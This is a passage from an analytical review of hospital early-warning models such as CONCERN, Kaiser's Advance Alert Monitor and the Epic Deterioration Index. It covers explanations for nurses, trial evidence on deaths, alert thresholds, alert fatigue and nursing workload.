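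Reading the explanation as a list of treatments is dangerous. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may mistake the patterns in an explanation for causes. The risk is clearest with counterfactual explanations, which show how a patient's values would have to differ for the prediction to change. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) give an example from a deterioration model, where the patient would drop out of the riskiest 5% with a slower pulse, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less oxygen from the mask. As with the oxygen points in NEWS2, turning the oxygen down would lower the score but could harm the patient.

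Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and see what the model predicts. Ward staff could then check directly what the score would be if the last respiratory rate was a charting error, a question SHAP is poorly suited to answering. This method has the same limit as the counterfactual explanation, since the new prediction would be for a patient who naturally had that value, not one who reached it through treatment.

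Babic and colleagues would not accept an opaque model for some decisions, even with added explanations. They imagine a hospital that uses predicted kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines. They think fairness calls for an interpretable model in that case, even if it is somewhat less accurate, so that everyone can know the rules in advance.

### What nurses want, and whether it helps them decide

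Explanations seem to make staff more willing to accept a model, but acceptance is poor evidence that an explanation is good. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that gave no information about the recommendation produced similar levels of reported trust to real ones.

The best account of what nurses want comes from *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight nurses and nine doctors and physician assistants who had used CONCERN, a deterioration tool, on real patients for one to six months. Clicking its coloured icon showed them five groups of factors, such as the content of nursing notes and the frequency of vital signs, and how important each was for the patient.

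The nurses wanted to know what the tool takes into account in general and what had changed their current patient's score. One wanted to see "what piece of it is causing the algorithm" to rate a patient as unstable. Many interviewees hoped to find a single value that had turned the icon yellow or red. There may be no such value when a model includes interactions between inputs. For the invented patient, part of the rise in the score came from the combination of fast breathing and frequent charting.

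Some said they needed little explanation because the score was only one of many things they considered. Others wanted proof that the tool helped patients, from a published study or from a colleague who had caught a deterioration because of it. Some wanted a recommended action for each score, which CONCERN does not provide. A hospital can meet the last two requests without explaining individual predictions, by running a trial and agreeing on a response to each colour.

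No staff member asked for a measure of accuracy unprompted. Staff mostly judged the tool by whether it agreed with their own impression of the patient, and one nurse said they would trust it less if it showed a green icon for a patient who worried them. This test is natural but risky, because a tool that always agreed with the nurse would seem very trustworthy but would never find a patient the nurse had missed.

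Brown and colleagues compared different explanations directly. They showed 39 nurses and doctors five made-up patients whom a neural network had rated as high risk, with three explanations for each. One divided the prediction among the inputs, much as SHAP does. The second was a counterfactual explanation, and the third was a rule, a short list of conditions that would keep the patient in the high-risk group almost regardless of the other values. Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation on a scale from −2 to +2:

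| Explanation | "Increased my trust in the model" | "Increased my understanding of the model" |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of the inputs | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Contributions scored highest, but even their trust score was only about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". About three-quarters of the participants preferred to see only the few most important inputs. After going through the cases, doctors rated explanations as more important than they had at the start, while nurses' ratings did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses' work follows protocols more closely, so knowing the reasons for a score is less likely to change what they do. This fits earlier research they cite, which found that nurses look for information they can act on directly.

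The study asked participants to rank the five findings that best showed the patient was at risk, and let them revise the ranking after each explanation. They changed an average of 0.7 places each time. This shows that explanations can shift attention, but not whether they shift it towards the right findings. Since every patient was meant to look high-risk, the study also couldn't show whether greater trust would have led anyone to accept a false alarm.

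The doctors in Bergomi and colleagues' study also liked SHAP best. It was the favourite in 72% of the ratings by infectious disease specialists and 44% of those by emergency doctors, some of whom preferred a decision tree because it resembled the flowcharts they already used. Two doctors who thought aloud during the test spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP explanation and more than 30 on each tree. If a hospital has decided to show explanations, these are good reasons to choose SHAP for a busy ward, but they don't show that nurses will make better decisions with it, and the same doctors accepted most of the wrong predictions.

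Showing nurses how a score works can also change the score. In the CONCERN interviews, only the nurses worried about whether they were charting "correctly" for the tool. Some had changed what they entered, or said they would, to make the score match their own view of the patient. The developers designed CONCERN to use nurses' existing charting without adding to it. If nurses learn from the explanation that extra entries raise the score and start adding them on purpose, the model will be applied to a different kind of record from the kind it was trained on.

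## Whether earlier warnings improve patients' outcomes

Supporters of an early warning system usually claim that the model predicts deterioration well, that staff act sooner because of it, and that patients do better as a result. Researchers can test the first claim on old records. Testing the second requires knowing what staff did and when, and testing the third requires comparing patients whose staff had the warnings with similar patients whose staff did not. A model can predict deterioration well without making staff act sooner or patients do better. After a hospital starts using a model, patients can also do better for reasons that have little to do with its predictions.

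### The CONCERN trial

The best evidence that an opaque model can reduce deaths on hospital wards comes from the trial of CONCERN. Every hour, the system uses the past 24 hours of a patient's record to predict whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24. Its inputs include how often nurses chart, what they write, when they check the patient, and which medicines they give or withhold. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024), the supplement to the trial's journal version, gives the example of a nurse who withholds a dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is around 60 instead of the usual 90.

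Such decisions are in the record, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (2021), which explains the thinking behind CONCERN, notes that hospital staff rarely view this kind of charting. CONCERN puts its coloured icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The icon does not interrupt them, and the hospitals in the trial kept their existing rules about when to escalate.

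Rossetti and colleagues ran the trial for a year in each of two health systems in the northeastern United States, between October 2020 and October 2022. A computer randomly assigned 37 wards and intensive care units to show the icon and 37 to usual care. The analysis covers 60,893 hospital stays. For each stay, the researchers recorded the first thing that went wrong, if anything did:

| First event | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
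|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.644 |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 |
| None before discharge | 30,754 | 25,521 | 1.107 |

The hazard ratio of 0.644 for death means that, at any given point in their stay, patients on CONCERN units died at about 64% of the rate on the other units. The confidence interval runs from 0.532 to 0.778, so chance is an unlikely explanation. There were 5.5 deaths per 1,000 stays on CONCERN units and 9.5 on the others, a difference of one death for every 250 stays. The difference in cardiac arrests could easily be due to chance, and readmissions within 30 days were about equally common in both groups.

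Unplanned moves to intensive care rose, even though the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (2021), listed them among the bad outcomes that the system was meant to reduce. Rossetti and colleagues later treated the rise as a sign that patients were reaching intensive care in time to benefit. This interpretation fits the earlier research on delay, but they changed the outcome's meaning from bad to good after seeing the results.

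The extra moves, about three per 1,000 stays by the adjusted ratio, also take up beds. In *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*, a summary for doctors, Liu is enthusiastic about CONCERN but advises hospitals to expand intensive care before installing it.

The trial offers less support for the other two claims. During development, the model had an average AUROC of 0.95 and an accuracy of 97%. The accuracy figure means little because about 92% of the usual-care stays had none of the four events, so a model that never flagged anyone would have been correct for about 92% of them. The trial also doesn't directly show whether staff acted sooner, because its outcomes did not include the time between a change of colour and a visit to the patient. The increase in moves to intensive care is the main sign that staff did anything differently.

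### Deaths after the first event

The five rows of the table add up to the number of stays in each group, so each stay appears once, at its first event. If a patient moved to intensive care on Monday and died there on Thursday, the table includes the move but not the death. The journal version uses the same counts, because the death rates NEJM Clinician reports from it, 0.55% and 0.95%, match 181 out of 33,024 and 265 out of 27,869.

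CONCERN may therefore not have prevented these deaths, because the patients may have died after moving to intensive care, when the trial no longer counted deaths. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths as first events and 447 moves to intensive care. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more moves. Even if all 58 extra patients had later died, more than half of the reduction in deaths would remain.

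The adjusted hazard ratios give a less favorable estimate of about 100 fewer deaths and 100 more moves to intensive care. The hidden deaths would cancel the whole benefit only if all the extra patients died in intensive care, and most patients there survive. In the study by Churpek and colleagues, a third of the patients who waited longest for an intensive care bed died. At that rate, hidden deaths would cancel about a third of the benefit.

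Patients who had sepsis or a cardiac arrest also left the death count while still alive. Together with those who moved to intensive care, they made up 6.3% of the CONCERN group and 7.5% of the usual-care group. If 20% of these patients later died in both groups, total deaths would be 1.8% and 2.4%, a larger absolute gap than the reported one. For the gap to disappear, 30% of them would have to die in the CONCERN group against 20% in the usual-care group, which would be strange for a system that seems to get patients into intensive care earlier.

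The trial may also have missed deaths in a second, more serious way. The researchers left out patients who had a do-not-resuscitate or comfort care order before any of the events. Doctors often write such orders during a stay, and a red icon could prompt them to discuss one with the patient. If a dying patient on a CONCERN unit chose comfort care after that conversation, the patient would drop out of the trial. On a usual-care unit, where nobody had the conversation, the same patient would stay in the trial and count as a death. One such patient in every 250 to 330 stays would be enough to produce the whole difference in deaths. The conversation might be good for the patient, but it would not have prevented the death.

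A count of every death in the two groups, including deaths after comfort care orders, would resolve both problems. Rossetti and colleagues promised to share anonymised outcome data with approved investigators within six months of publication, so an outside team could attempt that count if the data include later deaths.

The two groups also differed slightly by chance. The usual-care group had 12 intensive care units to the CONCERN group's 9, and its patients had somewhat more chronic illness. Adjusting for these and other differences hardly changed the result for deaths, from 0.636 to 0.644, but it shrank the apparent reduction in sepsis from 18% to 7.5%.

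CONCERN probably reduced deaths, but the estimated reduction of a third is likely too high, because an effect that large would be surprising from an icon that nobody had to respond to.

### Length of stay, and what the trial tested

Rossetti and colleagues say that stays were 11.2% shorter with CONCERN, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 means a reduction of 8.6%. The average stay was 157.9 hours with CONCERN and 172.7 hours without it, which is also a difference of 8.6%, or about 15 hours. Liu's summary repeats the 11% next to a ratio of 0.91.

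Even the 8.6% may be too high. The calculation behind it adjusted for age, chronic illness and several other factors but not for time in intensive care, and the usual-care group had more intensive care units. Intensive care patients probably stay in hospital longer regardless of which icon their nurses see. In a separate analysis that did adjust for intensive care, patients in the CONCERN group went home alive at a rate about 11% higher than patients in the usual-care group, so CONCERN does seem to have shortened stays somewhat.

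The trial cannot show whether the model's opacity affected patients' outcomes. Staff could see the factors behind each score, a trend line covering up to 72 hours and a scale comparing the patient with others in the hospital. They also had training, pocket cards and posters. Researchers would have to show staff on some units only the icon to find out whether the explanations mattered. Testing whether the boosted trees mattered would require comparing them with a readable model that used the same charting, such as the plain logistic regression that Wan and colleagues tried.

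Anyone who cites CONCERN in support of a different opaque model needs those trials, because the existing evidence covers only one model, with one screen, using nurses' charting from four hospitals. A hospital that wants to install CONCERN itself doesn't need them, because it would be installing the whole package.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, which owns 21 hospitals in northern California, chose a different arrangement. Its system, the Advance Alert Monitor, estimates every hour the risk that a patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. Ward staff never see the score. When the risk reaches 8%, the system alerts a specially trained nurse who works remotely. This nurse reviews the patient's record and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor can start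 urgent treatment, ask for a palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then checks that everyone follows through.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports the results of a programme to identify patients at risk of deteriorating, which 19 hospitals adopted one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. The model is a logistic regression, which is not too complex for a statistician to follow. It has an AUROC of 0.82, identifies 49% of the patients who deteriorate, and generates one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

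The researchers calculated past scores for all patients so they could compare those who reached the alert threshold in hospitals with the programme to those who reached it in hospitals that did not have it yet. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for illness, trends over time and differences between hospitals, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (confidence interval 10% to 22%). Fewer patients went to intensive care with the programme, whereas more did in the CONCERN trial.

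Escobar estimates that warnings at Kaiser hospitals prevented three deaths per 1,000 ward patients, close to the four per 1,000 in the CONCERN trial. The Kaiser count is more complete than CONCERN's because it includes deaths after transfer to intensive care. It also includes patients with do-not-resuscitate orders and excludes only those who had chosen comfort care alone.

The researchers found no sign that hurrying to flagged patients led staff to neglect the rest. Among the half a million stays without an alert, deaths were about as common with the programme as without it.

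The study's design is a weakness because only the first three hospitals started in a random order. Managers scheduled the other 16 by location and the availability of training teams. Many of the comparison patients came from the year before the first hospital started. The researchers adjusted for the general fall in deaths over those years, but they can't be certain that the adjustment fully accounted for it.

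The Kaiser researchers could not find out how the programme worked. They compared vital-sign measurements, treatments and changes in care orders between the two groups and found no clinically important differences. Patients in the programme were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, but a referral does not explain why fewer died. Perhaps staff gave the same treatments earlier, which these comparisons could miss because the records did not show exactly what clinicians did after an alert or when. Escobar also accepts that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could be responsible. The study therefore provides good evidence that patients did better, but very little that staff acted sooner, which is how early warnings are supposed to help.

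Kaiser's arrangement also makes the score's opacity almost irrelevant on the ward. A colleague who has read the chart calls the ward nurse, who can ask what the problem is instead of having to interpret a number.

### One index, three responses

Three hospital groups have studied the Epic Deterioration Index in use, and each responded to its scores differently. At Stanford Hospital, an automated alert went to both the nurse and the doctor when a patient's score reached 65. It prompted them to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. In the hospital's own test of that threshold, sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 20%, meaning that the score missed four in five deteriorations and four in five alerts were false.

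Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated the scheme with a method called regression discontinuity. A patient whose score peaks at 64.5 and one whose score peaks at 65.5 are probably about equally ill, but only the second sets off an alert. If outcomes change gradually with the score and then jump at 65, the alert is the likely cause of the jump. In symbols,

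effect = risk just above 65 − risk just below 65

with the researchers estimating each risk from a line fitted to the patients on that side.

The analysis used 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold. At the threshold, the chance of a rapid response call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest dropped by 10.4 percentage points. The researchers repeated the calculation for patients whose scores nobody had seen and found no clear jump, which is reassuring. But the interval for the drop was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and it included zero when they added patients more than 9 points from the threshold. The death rate fell by 0.4 points, but the interval ranged from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 5.6, so the study can't exclude a large benefit or a large harm.

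It is also unclear how much the main result helped patients. A nurse who has just brought the doctor to the bedside has less reason to call the rapid response team, so some of the drop in calls may reflect visits by the doctor replacing visits by the team.

At RWJBarnabas Health, a group of hospitals in New Jersey, managers wanted more rapid response calls. A score above 60 sent a message straight to the rapid response team's phones. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software held the message back if the patient was already getting intensive or comfort care, or had set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. Nahass and colleagues published the results from 11 hospitals in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to Rutgers Health, they studied 23,132 high-risk patients. The share who had a rapid response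 call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, moves to intensive care did not rise significantly, and the share who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

Pennic writes that the study "proved" that the alerts drove the reduction. A comparison of patients before and after a change can't prove that, because the patients may have changed too. Suppose 1,000 patients reach the red zone in a year and 231 of them die. If nurses then chart more completely, and 242 milder cases also reach the red zone and survive, the death rate falls from 23.1% to 18.6% even though the same number of patients die.

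The patients do seem to have differed. The odds of death were 24% lower in the raw figures, but 18% lower after adjustment for risk. So about a quarter of the apparent improvement probably came from differences that the researchers could measure, and there may have been others that they could not.

The extra calls seem too few to explain the whole benefit. An 18% reduction in the odds of death is about 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients, while the number who had a call rose by 122 per 1,000. More than one in four of the extra calls would have had to save a life, which seems too many for patients who would not otherwise have had a call. Some of the benefit may have come from calls that would have happened anyway but now happened sooner. The researchers credit staff education and greater awareness as well as the alerts. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior researcher, said that the benefit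 came from "the partnership around the algorithm".

The third group tried the index without such a partnership. *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* (2025) describes a pilot on a 30-bed unit at a large academic hospital, with support from the University of Minnesota. Coloured icons flagged patients on a list, and the charge nurses, who run the shift, were supposed to examine each flagged patient. The nurses recorded a response to 18.6% of the alerts. Among 301 high-risk patients, the researchers found no significant change in deaths, length of stay or moves to intensive care.

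The reason seems to be that the alerts came too late to speed up doctors' decisions. Doctors had typically acted about eight hours ahead of the alert before the pilot, and six hours ahead of it during the pilot.

| Hospitals | Who received the alert | Response | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | The patient's nurse and doctor | A meeting with a checklist | No clear change |
| RWJBarnabas | The rapid response team | An urgent assessment | 23.1% before, 18.6% after |
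| Minnesota pilot | Anyone who opened the list | A charge nurse's visit, rarely recorded | 10.3% before, 13.1% after |

The Minnesota figures represent about 16 and 19 deaths, far too few to suggest harm or to rule out a benefit. The thresholds, patients and study designs also differed, so the table does not show which response is best. But the index was essentially the same in all three places, and its accuracy can't explain why staff in New Jersey went to many more bedsides while staff in the Minnesota pilot mostly recorded no response.

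### An accurate model that changed one plan

The clearest example of good prediction without any effect is MARS-ED, a trial in an emergency department in Maastricht, in the Netherlands. Van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues published it in *Nature Communications* in December 2025. They tested the RISKINDEX, a machine-learning score that uses a patient's age, sex and blood tests to predict death within 31 days. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (2024) cites AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98 for the score from three other hospitals.

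In the trial, the model's score had an AUROC of 0.84, well above that of the doctors' own judgement, according to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026). Before seeing the score, doctors answered questions about how concerned they were, how ill the patient seemed and whether the patient's death would surprise them. Their answers had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76, and the standard scores, including NEWS, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75.

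The researchers randomly assigned 1,303 patients to ordinary care with or without the score. Doctors who saw the score changed their treatment plan for 1 patient out of 644. Forty-five patients died in each group, and admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar.

The trial had so few deaths that it could have missed a fall in mortality from 7% to about 5%. But a hidden benefit seems unlikely, because a score can save a patient only if someone acts differently, and doctors reported changing only one plan. They reported changes in a questionnaire, according to Syfrah's copy of the trial registration, and a doctor might have watched a patient more closely without calling it a change of plan.

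The score was higher than the doctors expected in 27% of cases and lower in 25%. Several features of the trial may explain why they still left their plans unchanged. They saw the score only after they had examined the patient and drawn up a preliminary plan, so it could affect care only by changing their minds. It was based on blood tests that were already available to them. And a high risk of dying within a month does not show which treatment to give. The patient may have advanced cancer, which the doctor probably already knows about, or an infection that is already being treated with antibiotics.

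It is therefore understandable that the subgroup of doctors who rated the score's added value gave it a median rating of only 2. A low rating does not mean that the score predicts poorly. If it had arrived at triage, before anyone had made a plan, it might have changed the order in which doctors saw patients, but this trial did not test that.

### Why a weaker score can save more lives

The seven steps from a measurement to effective treatment explain how a middling score can go with better outcomes while an accurate one changes nothing. For deaths, the later steps reduce to a short product:

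lives saved = D × s × u × r × e

Here D is the number of patients who would die under usual care, s is the share of them that the model flags, and u is the share of those flagged whose danger staff have not yet recognised. Of the patients in this last group, r is the share for whom staff act sooner because of the alert, and e is the share of those patients that the earlier action saves.

In a hypothetical hospital, 20 of every 1,000 patients would die. A model flags half of these 20, and staff had missed half of those flagged. A dedicated team acts on 80% of the alerts, and earlier treatment saves a quarter of the patients it reaches. The model therefore saves 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 lives, or one per 1,000 patients. A better model that flags 80% of the patients who would die would save only one life per 10,000 patients if staff acted on 5% of its alerts, with the other figures unchanged.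 Getting staff to act on 80% of the better model's alerts would multiply its benefit by 16, whereas making the model perfect would raise its benefit by a quarter.

Accuracy measured on old records mostly reflects how many deteriorating patients a model flags. It doesn't measure how often staff respond to a warning, and it gives little information about how often a response helps. The studies differ greatly in both. In Maastricht, staff almost never responded. In the Minnesota pilot, responding rarely helped because doctors had usually acted already. Kaiser's model missed half of the deteriorating patients, but Kaiser paid nurses to make sure that someone examined those it found.

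Staff may not respond to a score even when they can understand it. Escobar summarises an earlier study in which Bedoya and colleagues automated NEWS. Intensive care admissions and deaths did not change, clinicians were frustrated by the number of alerts, and ward nurses largely ignored them. In a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, staff received alerts from a more complex model. Their patients went home sooner than those in the control group, but about as many died or went to intensive care.

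CONCERN is harder to fit into this account, since it worked through the same kind of passive icon that failed in the Minnesota pilot. One possible explanation is that u depends on who sees the alert. The Epic index mostly repeats vital signs and blood tests that doctors follow anyway. CONCERN shows the doctor, who has to order the treatment, that a nurse has been checking a patient every two hours. The nurse already knows this, but the doctor might not otherwise find out until the nurse called. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. Researchers could do so by asking doctors, whenever an icon turned red, whether they already knew that the nurse was worried.

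Another randomised trial fits the idea that alerts help most when they contain something new to the person who acts. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested a model that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying, and warns doctors about patients at high risk. The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. In the group with warnings, 3.6% of patients died within 90 days, significantly fewer than in the comparison group. Doctors can see signs of a heart attack in an electrocardiogram, but are unlikely to be able to estimate a general risk of death from one. The model is also about as opaque as a model can be, so the trial is evidence that opacity does not stop doctors from acting on a warning. It is weaker evidence about nurses, because the warnings went to doctors.

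### How much credit belongs to the model

Every programme that seems to have reduced deaths changed more than one thing. Kaiser introduced a predictive model, remote nurses, rapid response nurses with no other patients, a standard procedure for palliative care and training for everyone involved. Some of these changes could save lives on their own. A nurse free to walk the wards all day and check on anyone who seems unwell might find many of the patients the model would flag.

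To separate these effects, a hospital group could randomly assign its wards to usual care, the response team alone, the team with alerts from NEWS, or the team with alerts from the opaque model. Suppose, for illustration, that the team alone saved 1.5 more lives per 1,000 patients than usual care, the team with NEWS saved 2.5 more, and the team with the opaque model saved 3 more. Of those 3 lives, 1.5 would be due to the team, 1 to adding NEWS alerts, and 0.5 to using the opaque model instead of NEWS.

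None of the studies here compared a simple score with an opaque one while having the same team respond to both. CONCERN's comparison wards had usual care. The Kaiser hospitals went from no programme to the full one, and Escobar leaves to future research how much of the benefit came from the model and how much from the response. These studies can therefore support the premise that a tested tool does more good than harm, at least for CONCERN, but not the premise that no transparent tool would do as well.

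In Connecticut, eCARTv5's advantage over NEWS was that it raised fewer false alarms, so a team with time to answer every alert might save about as many lives with either score. The opaque model would save more only if false alarms used up the team's time or led nurses to stop responding, as seems to have happened with the automated NEWS.

Nurses deserve part of the credit for CONCERN's results, because the model measures their work. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. If a ward is so short of staff that nurses can't make extra checks on a patient who worries them, the icon may stay green. The trial found a benefit even though it ran during the pandemic, when many hospitals were short of nurses. But a hospital that cut nursing posts because it had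 CONCERN would be cutting the work that the model's predictions depend on.

Hospital groups could test whether an opaque score prevents more deaths than NEWS without much additional work. Kaiser and RWJBarnabas each introduced a response system in one hospital after another. The next group to do so could randomize both the order of the hospitals and which of the two scores each hospital's team responds to. If deaths fell equally in both sets of hospitals, the group could use NEWS, which its nurses can check by hand.

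## Whether alerts save or cost nursing time

Replacing NEWS with an opaque score also changes how nurses spend their shifts. For every alert, someone leaves other work undone to go to a bedside. Nursing efficiency here means the benefit to patients per hour of nursing work.

Employing fewer nurses does not make a hospital more efficient if the harm to patients outweighs the value of the hours saved. Faster charting frees time, but patients benefit only if nurses spend that time on their care. Shorter stays, like those in the CONCERN trial, make beds available sooner, but nurses must also spend time admitting the next patients. An alert system that adds work can still raise efficiency if the extra hours help patients more than the same hours of ordinary care would.

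### The cost of finding one patient

Take a ward with 25 beds over 40 days, which makes 1,000 patient-days. Suppose a patient deteriorates on 20 of them. The ward's model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of the uneventful patient-days unflagged. Then

true alerts = 20 × 0.60 = 12

false alerts = 980 × 0.10 = 98

positive predictive value = 12 / 110 = 11%.

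If a nurse needs 10 minutes to check each alert, the 110 alerts take 1,100 minutes, or about 92 minutes per true alert. If staff were already aware of half the patients with true alerts, that doubles to about three hours for each patient nobody had noticed.

Three hours of checking is probably worthwhile if it finds a patient who might otherwise die. Checking alerts also takes up little of a ward's nursing time. *Impact of Nurse Staffing Levels on Patient Fall Rates* reports that patients on general wards in 11 Japanese facilities had an average of 1.99 hours of nursing time each in the day shift and 1.47 in the night shift. At that staffing level, 1,000 patient-days include 3,460 nursing hours, and checking the alerts would take about 18 of them, or 0.5%.

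The load changes quickly when the hospital moves the alert threshold. These invented but realistic figures are for the same ward:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Minutes per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45% | 95% | 9 | 49 | 16% | 64 |
| Middle | 60% | 90% | 12 | 98 | 11% | 92 |
| Low | 75% | 80% | 15 | 196 | 7% | 141 |

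The last column shows averages, which understate the time needed to find each extra patient at a lower threshold. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds 3 more patients but produces 101 more alerts, so each extra patient takes 337 minutes. A hospital choosing a threshold should look at this figure, because the average includes the easy cases that it would have found anyway.

*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* gives an example from a simple points score for frail older patients. The researchers considered also sending an alert whenever any single vital sign was extreme. On a 24-bed ward over 10 days, this would find about one more true event but add about 14 alarms, 13 of them false. At 10 minutes per alarm, nurses would spend well over two hours to find that one event.

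### How many alerts a ward can absorb

A hospital also has to consider whether staff are free to answer alerts. In *Using workload capacity indicators to evaluate rule-based early warning tools*, Van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2026) calculated how often four points-based scores would have triggered alerts during 683,617 admissions to 11 Australian hospitals. NEWS2 produced 1.9 to 5.5 alerts per 100 patient-days, depending on the threshold. Two Australian scores produced 1.0 to 3.8, and a third, Between the Flags, produced 4.1 to 18.

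In slides on the same work, *Using workload indicators to evaluate patient deterioration early warning tools*, Van der Vegt (2024) compares alert rates with what staff can handle. An emergency team covering a whole hospital can handle about 2 alerts per 100 patient-days, a senior doctor responsible for 20 to 30 patients can handle 6, and a ward's own nurses and doctors can handle 12. In the invented example, the high threshold produces 5.8 alerts per 100 patient-days, the middle one 11 and the low one 21. A ward team could just about keep up with the middle threshold, but an emergency team could not, and none of these groups could keep up with the low one.

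Hospitals already seem to reason this way. Van der Vegt counts 19 studies of hospitals introducing machine-learning scores, and in 16 of them the alert rate decided the threshold. This is sensible, but it means that the size of the team partly determines how many deteriorating patients the model finds. Van der Vegt also shows that hospitals can adjust a points score in the same way. At their own emergency thresholds, the two Australian scores that produce fewer alerts were about 41% less sensitive than NEWS2. Raising the NEWS2 threshold for an emergency call from 7 to 9 would lower its sensitivity to about the same level as theirs, with a much better positive predictive value.

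A vendor can make any model look less burdensome by letting it miss more patients, so comparisons of alert counts are fair only at equal sensitivity, as *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) points out. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) makes such a comparison in intensive care. When each caught about 40% of the periods before a cardiac arrest, NEWS2 produced 757 alarms per 1,000 bed-days and the learned model produced about 46. If each alarm took 10 minutes, the difference would be almost 120 hours per 1,000 bed-days.

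No intensive care unit would save those hours. Many patients there have abnormal vital signs all day, so a score made for ordinary wards alarms constantly, and few nurses would spend 10 minutes on each alarm. Nurses there are also usually close to the patient already. eCARTv5 halved false alerts on Connecticut wards, and that result is a better guide to what a ward might gain. In the invented example, the same reduction would remove 49 false alerts and save about 8 hours per 1,000 patient-days.

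### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive many alerts that need no action tend to respond to fewer of them, including the true ones, a pattern called alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* describes cognitive overload as one possible explanation. Under this explanation, clinicians accept fewer alerts as their work becomes heavier and more complex, and as more of the alerts contain nothing new.

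Fatigue can reverse the effect of lowering a threshold. Suppose nurses on the invented ward act on 90% of alerts at the high threshold but only 50% at the low one. They would then reach about 8 of the 9 patients flagged at the high threshold and only 7 or 8 of the 15 flagged at the low one, so sending 153 more alerts would slightly reduce the number of patients helped.

Many of the useless alerts are repeats. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* counted 895 sepsis alerts in a children's intensive care unit over three months, and 54% of them repeated an earlier one. A hospital can set a refractory period after each alert, during which the software sends no more alerts about the same patient. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (2026) tested periods of 12 and 24 hours. The risk is that a patient whom the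 nurse rightly judged stable at noon gets much worse by six and the software sends no new alert.

The 10 minutes don't account for the effects of interruptions. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones. She has just gone in to check one patient when a remote nurse tells her to go to another, who is at risk of falling. The first patient has to wait, and Susan has to remember what she was about to do. The story can't show how often this happens. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, worries that tools designed without nurses may make their work more burdensome.

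Some hospitals protect busy staff by sending alerts to someone else. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that the team behind Sepsis Watch chose rapid response nurses to receive its alerts because frontline staff were already tired of them. The emergency departments that use COMPOSER, another deep learning model for sepsis, gave the alerts to bedside nurses instead. According to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, the nurses passed about 55% of them on to doctors. Doctors didn't have to review the other 45%, but nurses had to look at every alert, and a hospital that counted only doctors' time would miss that work.

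### Whether opacity makes a false alert slower to dismiss

Rechecking the one reading that triggered a NEWS2 alert might take a nurse two minutes. With an opaque score, the nurse may have to examine the whole patient before feeling safe to dismiss the alert. But an opaque score could also take less time, since a nurse with no list of factors to read may just look at the patient and move on. Nobody seems to have timed this. Researchers could easily test it by sending nurses the same false alerts with and without the points that make up the score, and recording how long each alert takes to close.

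Surveys offer only indirect evidence about nursing time. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* reviews studies in which staff complained that they couldn't see how algorithms worked, but also about false alerts, fatigue and poor precision. The complaints about opacity don't show that it takes up more of nurses' time.

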